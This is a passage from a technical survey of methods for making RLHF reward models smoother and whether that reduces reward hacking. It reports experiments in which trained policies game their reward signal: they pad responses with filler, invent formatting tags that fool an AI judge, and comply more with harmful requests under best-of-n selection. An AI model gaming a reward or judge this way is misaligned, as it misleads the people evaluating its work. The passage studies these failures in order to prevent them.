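$$\frac{2.0 + 0.96 \times 1.0 + 0.96 \times 1.2}{1 + 0.96 + 0.96} \approx 1.41.$$

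On their test of similar questions that need different answers, the two methods together raised the share of correct choices from 53.6% to 57.3%. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 75.6% to 75.9%. The averaging contributed less than the synonyms, and it has two weaknesses. A response unlike anything in the training data has no neighbours, so averaging leaves its score unchanged even if that score is wrong. And because embedding models can give opposites a similarity above the threshold, as in Frias's drug example, the method could average the reward of a safe instruction with that of a dangerous one.

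### Training on changes that matter as well

A paraphrase penalty only trains a reward model to ignore changes in wording. Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome, which also trains the model to respond to changes in quality.

For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might add one false claim to an explanation of photosynthesis. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair, with the better version as the winner.

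To train the model to ignore superficial differences, Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated one. Two explanations of photosynthesis, one long and neatly formatted and the other short, might appear as answers to a question about tax returns. Neither is any use, so the pair counts as a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two rewards, the loss on a tie is

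$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.81 when they differ by one point and 1.13 when they differ by two. When the gap $\Delta$ between the rewards is small, the loss is approximately $\log 2 + \Delta^2/8$, so a tie label acts as a mild squared penalty on the gap.

Nobody rewrites the tied answers, so rewriting can't introduce errors. But a reward model could learn to give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still score relevant answers higher for being longer. The tie labels can also be wrong, since most people would prefer a polite irrelevant answer to an insulting irrelevant one.

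In practice, the training did carry over to relevant answers. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, each scoring one response at a time. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made with answers to other questions. The first results column is for held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the data set that supplied the training pairs.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
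|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome raised accuracy on both the original and the rewritten items, so the gap between them shrank only from 17.7 to 15.7 points. The paraphrase penalty narrowed the gap more but lowered accuracy on the originals. Crome may therefore improve accuracy in general more than it improves smoothness. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from Gemini. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly scored 72.7% on the rewritten items when Gemini wrote its training pairs, but 67.9% when the much smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote them.

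Every version of Crome trained with some kind of tie did better on average than one trained only on changes that matter. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On the rewritten items, the best results came from having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style, then treating the rewrite and the better answer as equal.

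Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to pick the best of several responses, with GPT-4 as judge. Excluding ties, Crome's pick won 67% of comparisons, whether it chose from 4 responses or 32. On harmful requests, choosing from more candidates made the responses less safe under both reward models, though less so with Crome. As the number of candidates increased from 2 to 32, the share of responses that complied rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model.

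### Smoothness along a response

A reward model reads a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can produce a score after each token, but standard training uses only the last score, and the earlier ones are mostly noise. A standard model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better of two responses 92.6% of the time after reading both in full, but 51.1% of the time after reading half of each.

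Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, makes the earlier scores meaningful with two penalties. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score, the additions to the usual loss are

$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k\big)^2 \;+\; 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-\bar r_K\big)^2.$$

The bar marks a score that the training step treats as fixed. The step therefore moves each earlier score towards a later one, but does not move the later score towards the earlier one.

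These penalties still allow sudden changes. Suppose a response begins "The capital of Australia is", and in the training data half the continuations say Canberra and earn 2 points while the other half say Sydney and earn $-2$. The best score before the city is the average, 0, and naming the city then raises or lowers it by 2 points. When the training loss is at its minimum, each score is the expected final reward given the text so far, so the penalties remove only changes the model could have predicted. In one example, a trained model's score fell sharply when a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 where it should have had 8.

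The method assumes that the model's final score is a good stand-in for the true reward, and that responses continue as they did in the training data. The second assumption gradually fails as the policy trains. Nikulkov also found that the early scores only approximate the expected final score, since their errors still correlate with the scores.

With both penalties, the Llama model's accuracy halfway through a response rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, and its final accuracy stayed at 92.5%. Too much smoothing lowers accuracy. In runs with only the token-to-token penalty, raising its weight from 3 to 10 reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 76.7% halfway through a response and from 91.5% to 87.3% at the end.

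The early scores can also help find mistakes in mathematical solutions. On ProcessBench, a test of this skill, a version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 out of 100. The best comparable model trained only on whether final answers were correct averaged 43.2, and a much larger model trained on labels for every step reached 78.3.

The main practical gain was efficiency, and neither evaluation suggested that the policy itself improved. PPO normally needs a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Using one unchanged network as both reward and value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. Responses from the resulting policy scored about as well on a separate reward model as those from a policy trained in the standard way. Another version, with a small trainable add-on for the value model, saved the same memory but took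 2% longer per step. In a comparison on 1,000 prompts with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, a policy trained with this version won 33.7% of the time and one trained in the standard way won 34.3%.

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also links the scores of successive stages of a response, taking into account how probable each continuation was. Probability matters because of the same expected-reward argument. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the next token has a 90% probability, that token can change the expected reward by at most 0.1, but an unlikely token can change it much more.

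Neither method compares one response with another, so "Dolphin and shark" and "Shark and dolphin" could each have a perfectly smooth series of scores and still end with different rewards.

### Constraints that ignore meaning

Other methods limit how steeply the reward can change as the model's internal representation of the input changes, regardless of what the change means to a reader. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from games, simulated robots, speech and images.

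A gradient penalty punishes steep slopes. With $e$ for the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input's tokens, one version adds

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\|\nabla_e r\| - L\big)^2$$

to the loss. If $L = 2$ and the slope at some input is 5, the penalty is $9\lambda$. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) uses a penalty of this kind when it learns rewards for simulated control tasks. For text, the drawback is that the penalty checks the slope only at the points where training measures it, and real words are far apart. The reward could be flat around each of two synonyms and still jump somewhere between them. The penalty is also expensive, because training has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative.

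Spectral normalisation limits the network's weights instead. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ stretches some directions more than others, and the largest stretch is the matrix's spectral norm. Dividing $W$ by this norm gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that limiting every layer also limits the whole network, because the Lipschitz constant of chained functions is at most the product of their individual constants. Computing the norm exactly is slow, so *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) estimates it with one fast step per update and shrinks only the matrices whose norm exceeds a chosen limit. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses an adjustable factor in the final layer to set the overall constant for a robot's controller.

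The limit can be too tight. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) reports that spectral normalisation hurt performance when many simulations ran in parallel, and suggests that a constant of 1 may be too strong an assumption there. For a language model, the guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Each block adds its output to its input, so even a block whose own constant is 1 can double a difference. After 32 additions, the guaranteed limit is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, adds to the problem because it multiplies activations by one another, so its steepness depends on their size as well as on the weights.

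Worst-case perturbation trains a model on the small change that does the most damage. Searching for the worst rewording at every training step would take too long, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out, so many methods change the embeddings instead. *RRPO* (2025) does this for a reward model that judges emotion in synthetic speech. It moves the internal representation by

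$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the step, and then trains on the result with the original label. If $g = (3,4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the step is $(0.3, 0.4)$ and raises the loss by about 2.5. In general the rise is about $\epsilon\|g\|$, so training against it discourages steep slopes, much as a gradient penalty does. Some methods for text allow only blends of a word's synonyms, which brings back a little human judgment about meaning.

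The same idea can work without retraining the reward model. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces each generated image's reward with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it. An image that scores 5 while its neighbours score 1 then gets a reward of 1. An image with an undeserved 5 would still keep it if all its neighbours also scored 5. Applied to text, the method could also lower rewards that are deserved, because a working program surrounded by broken near-copies would get a broken program's score.

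*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes randomised smoothing in connection with reward margins. The method adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common verdict. If that verdict is common enough, it provably stays the same within a certain distance of the input. For a choice between two responses, that distance is twice the noise's standard deviation when 97.7% of the noisy copies get the same verdict. This distance is measured in the space where the noise was added, so the guarantee applies to paraphrases only if they lie that close to the input in that space.

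Nobody appears to have published a test of a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation on a language reward model. Research on worst-case perturbation is further along. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares it with training on paraphrases, token swaps and inserted content, and studies RLHF reward models among other systems. Bukharin and colleagues retrain on whole responses found by an adversarial policy rather than on small perturbations. Ackermann and colleagues use a gradient penalty to smooth the training objective with respect to the policy's weights, but leave the reward model unchanged.

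### Costs and unfaithful paraphrases

These methods differ most in which inputs they treat as close.

| Method | What counts as close | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | A response and its automatic paraphrase | One paraphrase per response, and scoring both |
| Crome's ties | Two answers to an unrelated question | About 3.5 times as much training data, including the pairs that differ in quality |
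| Token-level smoothness | A response before and after one more token | Very little |
| Gradient penalty | Embeddings a tiny step apart | Differentiating a gradient |
| Spectral normalisation | Activations a short distance apart | A small calculation per layer |
| Worst-case perturbation | Embeddings within a fixed radius | At least one extra training pass |

Crome's figure understates the work involved. Gemini first writes about ten altered versions of each original example, and a filter then discards most of them, keeping the pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

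Only the paraphrase penalty directly requires two wordings of the same answer to get the same score, which makes it the closest to the human condition. It is also the most exposed to bad paraphrases. Suppose some of them accidentally drop a safety warning, and people would take two points off for that. In a simplified case, 90% of the relevant training examples show the correct two-point gap and the other 10% are faulty paraphrases. The model then learns the gap $g$ that minimises

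$$0.9\,(g-2)^2 + 0.1 \times 10\,g^2,$$

which is about 0.95. One faulty example in ten has cut the value of the warning by more than half. If the same 10% were tie labels in a Bradley–Terry loss, the learned gap would be about 1.7, because a false tie counts only as one evenly split vote. A lower $\alpha$ gives similar protection, at the price of less smoothness.

This problem may have affected the Safety results in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on the original items fell by 5.7 points with the penalty and by 4.8 with augmentation alone, so most of the loss seems to come from training on the paraphrases at all rather than from the strength of the penalty. Unfaithful paraphrases could explain the loss, but so could a closer fit to training data that contains no safety examples.

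Training on clumsy rewrites can make a model less consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a text classifier to give the same answer after random word swaps, deletions and repetitions. Its consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8% on one data set and hardly changed on another. The classifier was right only about 22% of the time on the first data set, so this is weak evidence about reward models. Still, a developer who wants a smoother reward model should have people check a sample of the paraphrases, especially those of refusals, warnings and instructions, before training on them.

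## Does a smoother reward model reduce reward hacking?

In theory, a smoother reward model should reduce reward hacking. Developers measure a reward model's errors on the responses in their data, but a trained policy writes different ones. If rewards can jump anywhere, a small average error on the data does not rule out a large error on the policy's responses. As *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) explains, an optimal policy may reach only outcomes that make up a vanishing share of the data, and the rewards for those outcomes can take any value without changing the average. Suppose a reward model's only error is to give one response in a million 10 points too many. Its average error on the data is 0.00001 points, but its error on a policy that learns to write only that response is 10 points. If the learned and true rewards were both smooth, the reward model would have to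 overrate many similar responses too, which would make the error easier to find.

### How much the error can grow

Let $r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one, with Lipschitz constants $L$ and $L^*$ under the same distance. If $D$ stands for the responses in the data and $P$ for the policy's responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}|r-r^*| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{D}|r-r^*| + (L+L^*)\,W(D,P).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that responses have to move to turn the data into the policy's output. Changing one response into another moves it by the distance between them. If four-fifths of the responses stay the same and the rest each have to move a distance of 1, $W$ is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if every response has to move by 0.2.

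The error $r - r^*$ changes by at most $L + L^*$ per unit of distance, so moving a response by 0.3 adds at most $0.3(L+L^*)$ to its error. Averaging over the set of moves with the smallest total distance proves the bound. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for predictive models in general. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a related one for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable".

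If the average error on the data is 0.1, both constants are 1, and $W$ is 0.2, the average error on the policy's responses is at most $0.1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. If $L$ is 5 instead, the bound rises to 1.3.

A limit on the error does not guarantee that the policy improves. In the same example, moving from the data to the policy's responses can raise the average learned reward by up to $L \times W = 0.2$ while lowering the true reward by up to $L^* \times W = 0.2$. Making the reward model smoother reduces the maximum rise in learned reward, so the score overstates quality by less, but the maximum fall in true reward doesn't depend on the reward model.

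Guaranteeing an improvement requires the error, $r - r^*$, to vary slowly, not just the reward. If the error changed by at most 0.3 per unit of distance, the learned and true gains could differ by at most 0.06, so a learned gain of 0.2 would mean a true gain of at least 0.14. A smoothness penalty limits only $L$, so it can't provide this guarantee.

### When the bound is too loose

The true reward may not be smooth. Ackermann and colleagues assume in their theory that it is, but they acknowledge that in reasoning tasks it could arguably be zero for everything except one correct answer in the right format. For the earlier pair of working and broken programs, $L^*$ is at least 29, so the bound is at least 6.1 points if the other figures stay the same. Reducing $L$ from 1 to 0.5 would lower the bound only to 6.0.

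The distance also grows with more optimisation. Picking the better of two responses shifts 25% of the probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring responses, and picking the best of 64 shifts 92%. If the shifted probability moves an average distance of 0.5, $W$ rises from about 0.13 to 0.46, and the bound with $L = L^* = 1$ rises from 0.35 to 1.02. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that the main source of error in searching for the best design using only past data is the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs.

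Dai, Chen and colleagues observed this drift in reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They fitted a model to the text in the reward model's training data and used it to flag responses containing any token that the data did not support at that point. The share of flagged responses rose during training. The reward model's comparisons of the policy's responses with the starting model's matched the gold model's 75.9% of the time for unflagged responses and 58.1% for flagged ones. This shows that errors grow as the policy leaves the data, but not that they grow in proportion to $W$, because a flag doesn't measure distance.

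Responses from unfamiliar language models have a similar effect. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on new prompts. A standard reward model's rank correlation with the gold model fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models that had not contributed to the training data.

One way to reduce reward hacking is to limit how far the policy can move instead of how steeply the reward can change. Dai and colleagues assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, which steers the policy away from them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a policy when its responses drift in the reward model's learned representation space, and reports that this leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty.

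The bound holds for any distance measure, but a poorly chosen one makes it useless. Frias's two opposite drug instructions are only 0.04 apart by cosine distance, so if people would value them 3 points apart, $L^*$ is at least 75.

Using human judgments of value to measure distance avoids this problem. If the distance between two responses is the difference in their true rewards, $L^*$ is at most 1 by definition, and faithful paraphrases are at distance zero. A policy that only learns to reword its answers then has $W = 0$, so its average error can't grow. This is the best theoretical argument for smoothness under a human metric, because it rules out reward hacking through wording alone. But for other changes, nobody can calculate $W$ under this metric without already knowing the true reward.

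### Smooth rewards that rise in the wrong direction

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every filler sentence, while people would take 0.01 points off. Each sentence moves the response by a distance of 0.02, and these distances add up. Both rewards are then smooth, changing by only half a point per unit of distance. After 50 filler sentences, the response has moved a distance of 1, the learned reward is half a point higher, and the true reward is half a point lower. The error has grown from 0 to 1, the most the bound allows for $L = L^* = 0.5$ at that distance. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to pad its responses.

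Smoothness removes jumps, but it leaves slopes in the wrong direction. A perfect metric wouldn't solve this. With the value distance and $L = 1$, the condition is

$$|r(a)-r(b)| \le |r^*(a)-r^*(b)|,$$

and $r = -r^*$ satisfies it. That reward model would reverse every human preference. The Bradley–Terry loss prevents such a reversal on the training pairs, but neither the loss nor the condition prevents one far away from them.

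A developer who knows that a reward model's scores change with a feature they shouldn't depend on can try to remove that effect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of features such as length. Ideally the training would compare each response with a version that differs only in length, but it is very hard to halve a response and change nothing else. Independence is a weaker requirement, because a model can meet it even if length still affects some of its scores.

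Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, don't need to list the unwanted features in advance. They split the representation into two parts and compute the reward from only one. A second network predicts preferences from the other part, and training makes this prediction as hard as possible, so that whatever predicts preference ends up in the part that determines the reward. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery and better policies in mathematics and dialogue. But if labellers consistently prefer longer answers, length predicts their labels, and it isn't obvious why the method would discard it.

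Reducing how much the reward rises with one feature can also push the policy toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalty made responses shorter, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Part of the effect may come from brevity, since a very short answer has little room for doubts, but the penalty still caused harm even though it varied smoothly with length.

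Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a fix that works from one that moves the problem to another feature. The result would also apply to a Lipschitz constant measured on fixed test pairs. To tell the two kinds of fix apart, developers have to examine what the policy writes after optimisation.

### Steadier features and centred rewards

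Several training methods do reduce reward hacking, and their descriptions often sound like smoothness. They hold different things steady.

An influential early example is GRM, short for Generalizable Reward Model, from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. A reward model's final layer usually starts with random weights, and training it can distort the features that the language model has already learned. GRM therefore keeps the original word-predicting layer alongside the reward layer and trains both on the same hidden states, with the loss

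$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, which was also the most stable, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ trains the model to write the preferred responses. This keeps the hidden states useful for generating text, but it doesn't directly limit how much the rewards of two similar responses can differ.

The gains were largest on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the same collection, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

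To test for reward hacking, the researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label 20,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on these labels and used them to select the best of up to 405 responses. Among reward models with 7 billion parameters, GRM reached an average gold reward of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for standard training. Under PPO, the gold reward started to fall early with the standard model but kept rising with GRM. GRM also still performed well when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

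These are strong results, but the gold model and the larger reward models all started from versions of Mistral 7B. GRM preserves more of the original model's features, so its scores might match the gold model's for reasons unrelated to human judgment. The researchers used no human labels in these experiments and did not report whether GRM scored paraphrases more consistently.

Hong and colleagues instead trace the problem to hidden states whose sizes vary too much, which produces extreme rewards. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty for any batch of training responses whose average reward is not zero:

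$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2,$$

where $|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch. If one of ten responses scores 20 and the others score 0, the average is 2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. If one scores 20 and another $-20$, the penalty is zero.

The method therefore limits extreme rewards only when opposite extremes don't balance them, so two paraphrases could still get rewards of 5 and $-5$ without penalty. In the paper's gradient, each response is pushed towards zero in proportion to its own reward, but the loss as written pushes every response in the batch equally. That loss acts mainly on what the winner's and loser's scores have in common, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain.

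The method helped in practice. Hong and colleagues trained a small policy for five passes over the prompts and tracked its gold reward. The gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalty.

In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the penalized reward model won 9.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for response length, compared with 8.4% for the policy trained with the standard one. Its responses were also 39% shorter. Other researchers had trained and published the standard reward model, so the two models may have differed in more than the penalty.

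Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 left the reward model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench almost unchanged, at 70.1% before and 70.0% after. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, which have subtle differences, but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts a policy's quality, which could explain why the policy improved anyway.

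### Flat regions in the policy's weights

The method that people most easily mistake for reward smoothing leaves the reward model alone. Ackermann and colleagues train the policy to maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J(\phi)$ is its average reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as the weights change. Training therefore favours regions where a small change in the weights makes little difference.

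The table compares this with a KL penalty and with no restraint. The first three result columns show win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The last two show true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with a language model as judge. The column headings give the policy's size in billions of parameters.

| Restraint | AlpacaFarm, 0.5 | AlpacaFarm, 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, 3 | GSM8K, 0.5 | GSM8K, 1.5 |
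|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The mathematics results are more convincing than the AlpacaFarm results because the researchers checked answers against the correct ones instead of relying on another model's judgments. Without restraint, the larger policy became worse than before training. Unrestrained policies added needless brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so those win rates partly measure agreement with one model's preferences.

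None of this makes the rewards of similar responses more alike. Suppose a policy can write one of two paraphrases, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. A single weight $\phi$ sets the probability $p = \sigma(\phi)$ of writing the higher-scoring one. The average reward is $2p$, and its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $2p(1-p)$. This gradient is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. The penalty therefore nearly vanishes once the policy almost always writes the higher-scoring paraphrase, even though the two scores still differ by 2.

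The theory behind the method is that flat regions in the weights correspond to flat regions among the responses, where few similar pairs have very different rewards. If the true reward is smooth, the reward model makes fewer errors there. But the first step of the proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise to them, which is not how a language model writes. It also assumes that the slope of the learned reward changes gradually. The experiments support the method, but they don't show that it works for this reason.

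Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could lead a policy to a region that is flat but wrong. They did not see this happen and did not know of any reward model with one. However, Tiwari and colleagues' adversarial sequences kept their high scores after small changes, which suggests that some reward models do have such regions.

A related method treats steep differences in reward as *more* trustworthy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares each response with a group of others to the same prompt. Let $A_j$ be its reward minus the group's average, and $\|h_j - \bar{h}\|$ the distance from its representation to the group's average. The ratio

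$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

is the smallest change in the weights of the final reward layer that could turn an above-average response into a below-average one, or the reverse. Training then multiplies the response's influence by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of change to guard against.

Suppose two responses both score half a point above average, one at distance 1 from the average representation and the other at distance 5. Their ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ they keep 90% and 50% of their influence. The method thus gives the same reward difference more influence over a short distance, where a smoothness penalty would reduce it most. Even so, it had a higher win rate than its competitors in most tests with a gold model. Protecting a policy from errors in the reward model's weights can reduce reward hacking without making similar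 inputs score alike.

### Starting close to the data

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to familiar responses before optimising it made reward hacking worse. A cautious developer might take this step if errors grow with distance. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy by direct preference optimisation at three settings of $\beta$, with higher values tying the policy more closely to its starting model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K.

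The damage measure adds up how far the learned reward exceeds true accuracy, each relative to its starting value. Damage was 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. The more conservative policies wrote responses closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, yet the three reward models disagreed more about those responses.

The evidence is weak. The paper reports one result per setting with no error bars, and three unrelated results would fall in this order one time in six. The strength of the penalty in the later training also depended on $\beta$, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the earlier stage. The measured variety of responses was nearly the same in all three policies, which does not fit the proposed explanation that conservative training makes responses less varied.

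The ranking may even be an artifact of the damage measure. At one point the gap for the least conservative policy was about minus three million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the formula had probably divided by a starting accuracy of almost zero. Any correct answer would then produce a very large negative gap. Negative gaps don't count toward the measure, so it would miss most of the hacking in that run.

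The result is still a useful warning about how people use the bound. $W$ is the distance *after* optimisation, and a policy that starts close to the data may not stay there. Even a policy near the centre of the data can have a large $W$, for example if it always writes one typical response and the data are varied.

Other experiments suggest that keeping a policy close to its starting point is a poor substitute for a better reward. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty brought no benefit and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, so the policy could move further from its starting point. On a summarising task, this raised one small policy's win rate, as judged by a gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty did as well. Resetting made no real difference for the largest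 Qwen policy in the same test.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary a reward model's smoothness under a human metric, hold everything else fixed, and track the gold reward as a policy optimises against the model. Among language reward models, the paraphrase penalty comes closest. A judge preferred the responses selected using it, but the penalty relies on automatic paraphrases, and the comparisons did not track quality as optimisation increased. Adv-RM allowed longer stable training by correcting wrongly high scores, whether or not they lay near a jump in reward. Experiments that round rewards into ties also remove reward differences between responses that people find quite different.

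Wynn and colleagues varied the metric on its own in a simulation. They began with an agent whose similarities matched a simulated person's values exactly, then corrupted those similarities step by step. The agent's average reward fell and it made more immoral choices under all three learning methods they tried. However, the agent learned from the true rewards, as in their experiments with people's ratings.

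## Should equally good responses get exactly the same reward?

The effect of a small difference in reward between equally good answers depends on the training algorithm. A reward model that scores two such answers 1.00 and 1.01 looks nearly perfect by any measure of smoothness. But group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, can give that 0.01 difference as much influence as a 1-point difference.

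### How training magnifies small differences

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $S$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Dividing by $S$ puts every group's advantages on the same scale.

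| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 3.00 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap. A smoothness penalty therefore changes nothing under GRPO if it shrinks every reward difference by the same factor. It helps only if it shrinks meaningless differences more than meaningful ones. The third row of the table shows that small differences do little harm when one response is clearly better. They do most harm when all the responses are about equally good.

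*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each reward as true quality plus noise. When the true qualities are close together, most of the spread in rewards is noise, and dividing by that spread scales the noise up to the size of a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

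One remedy is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, this raised a Llama policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, with GPT-4o as judge. It made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1 and free of noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement without the division. Its method multiplies the centred rewards by 6. The best response in a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore gets an advantage of 3, while the best in a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 gets 0.3. With the division, both would get 1.22. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the three training methods in its title differ mainly in how they handle this standard deviation.

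The other remedy is to make equally good responses tie exactly, since no rescaling can magnify a difference of zero.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue for exact ties. They start by splitting accuracy into two measures. Discriminative ability is how often a reward model scores the better of two unequal responses higher. Specificity is how often it gives two equally good responses the same score. Since continuous scores almost never match exactly, both measures use a tolerance $\epsilon$:

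$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid a \text{ better than } b\big),$$
$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ equally good}\big).$$

Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table shows the scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model.

| Answer | Title won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 |
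| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 |

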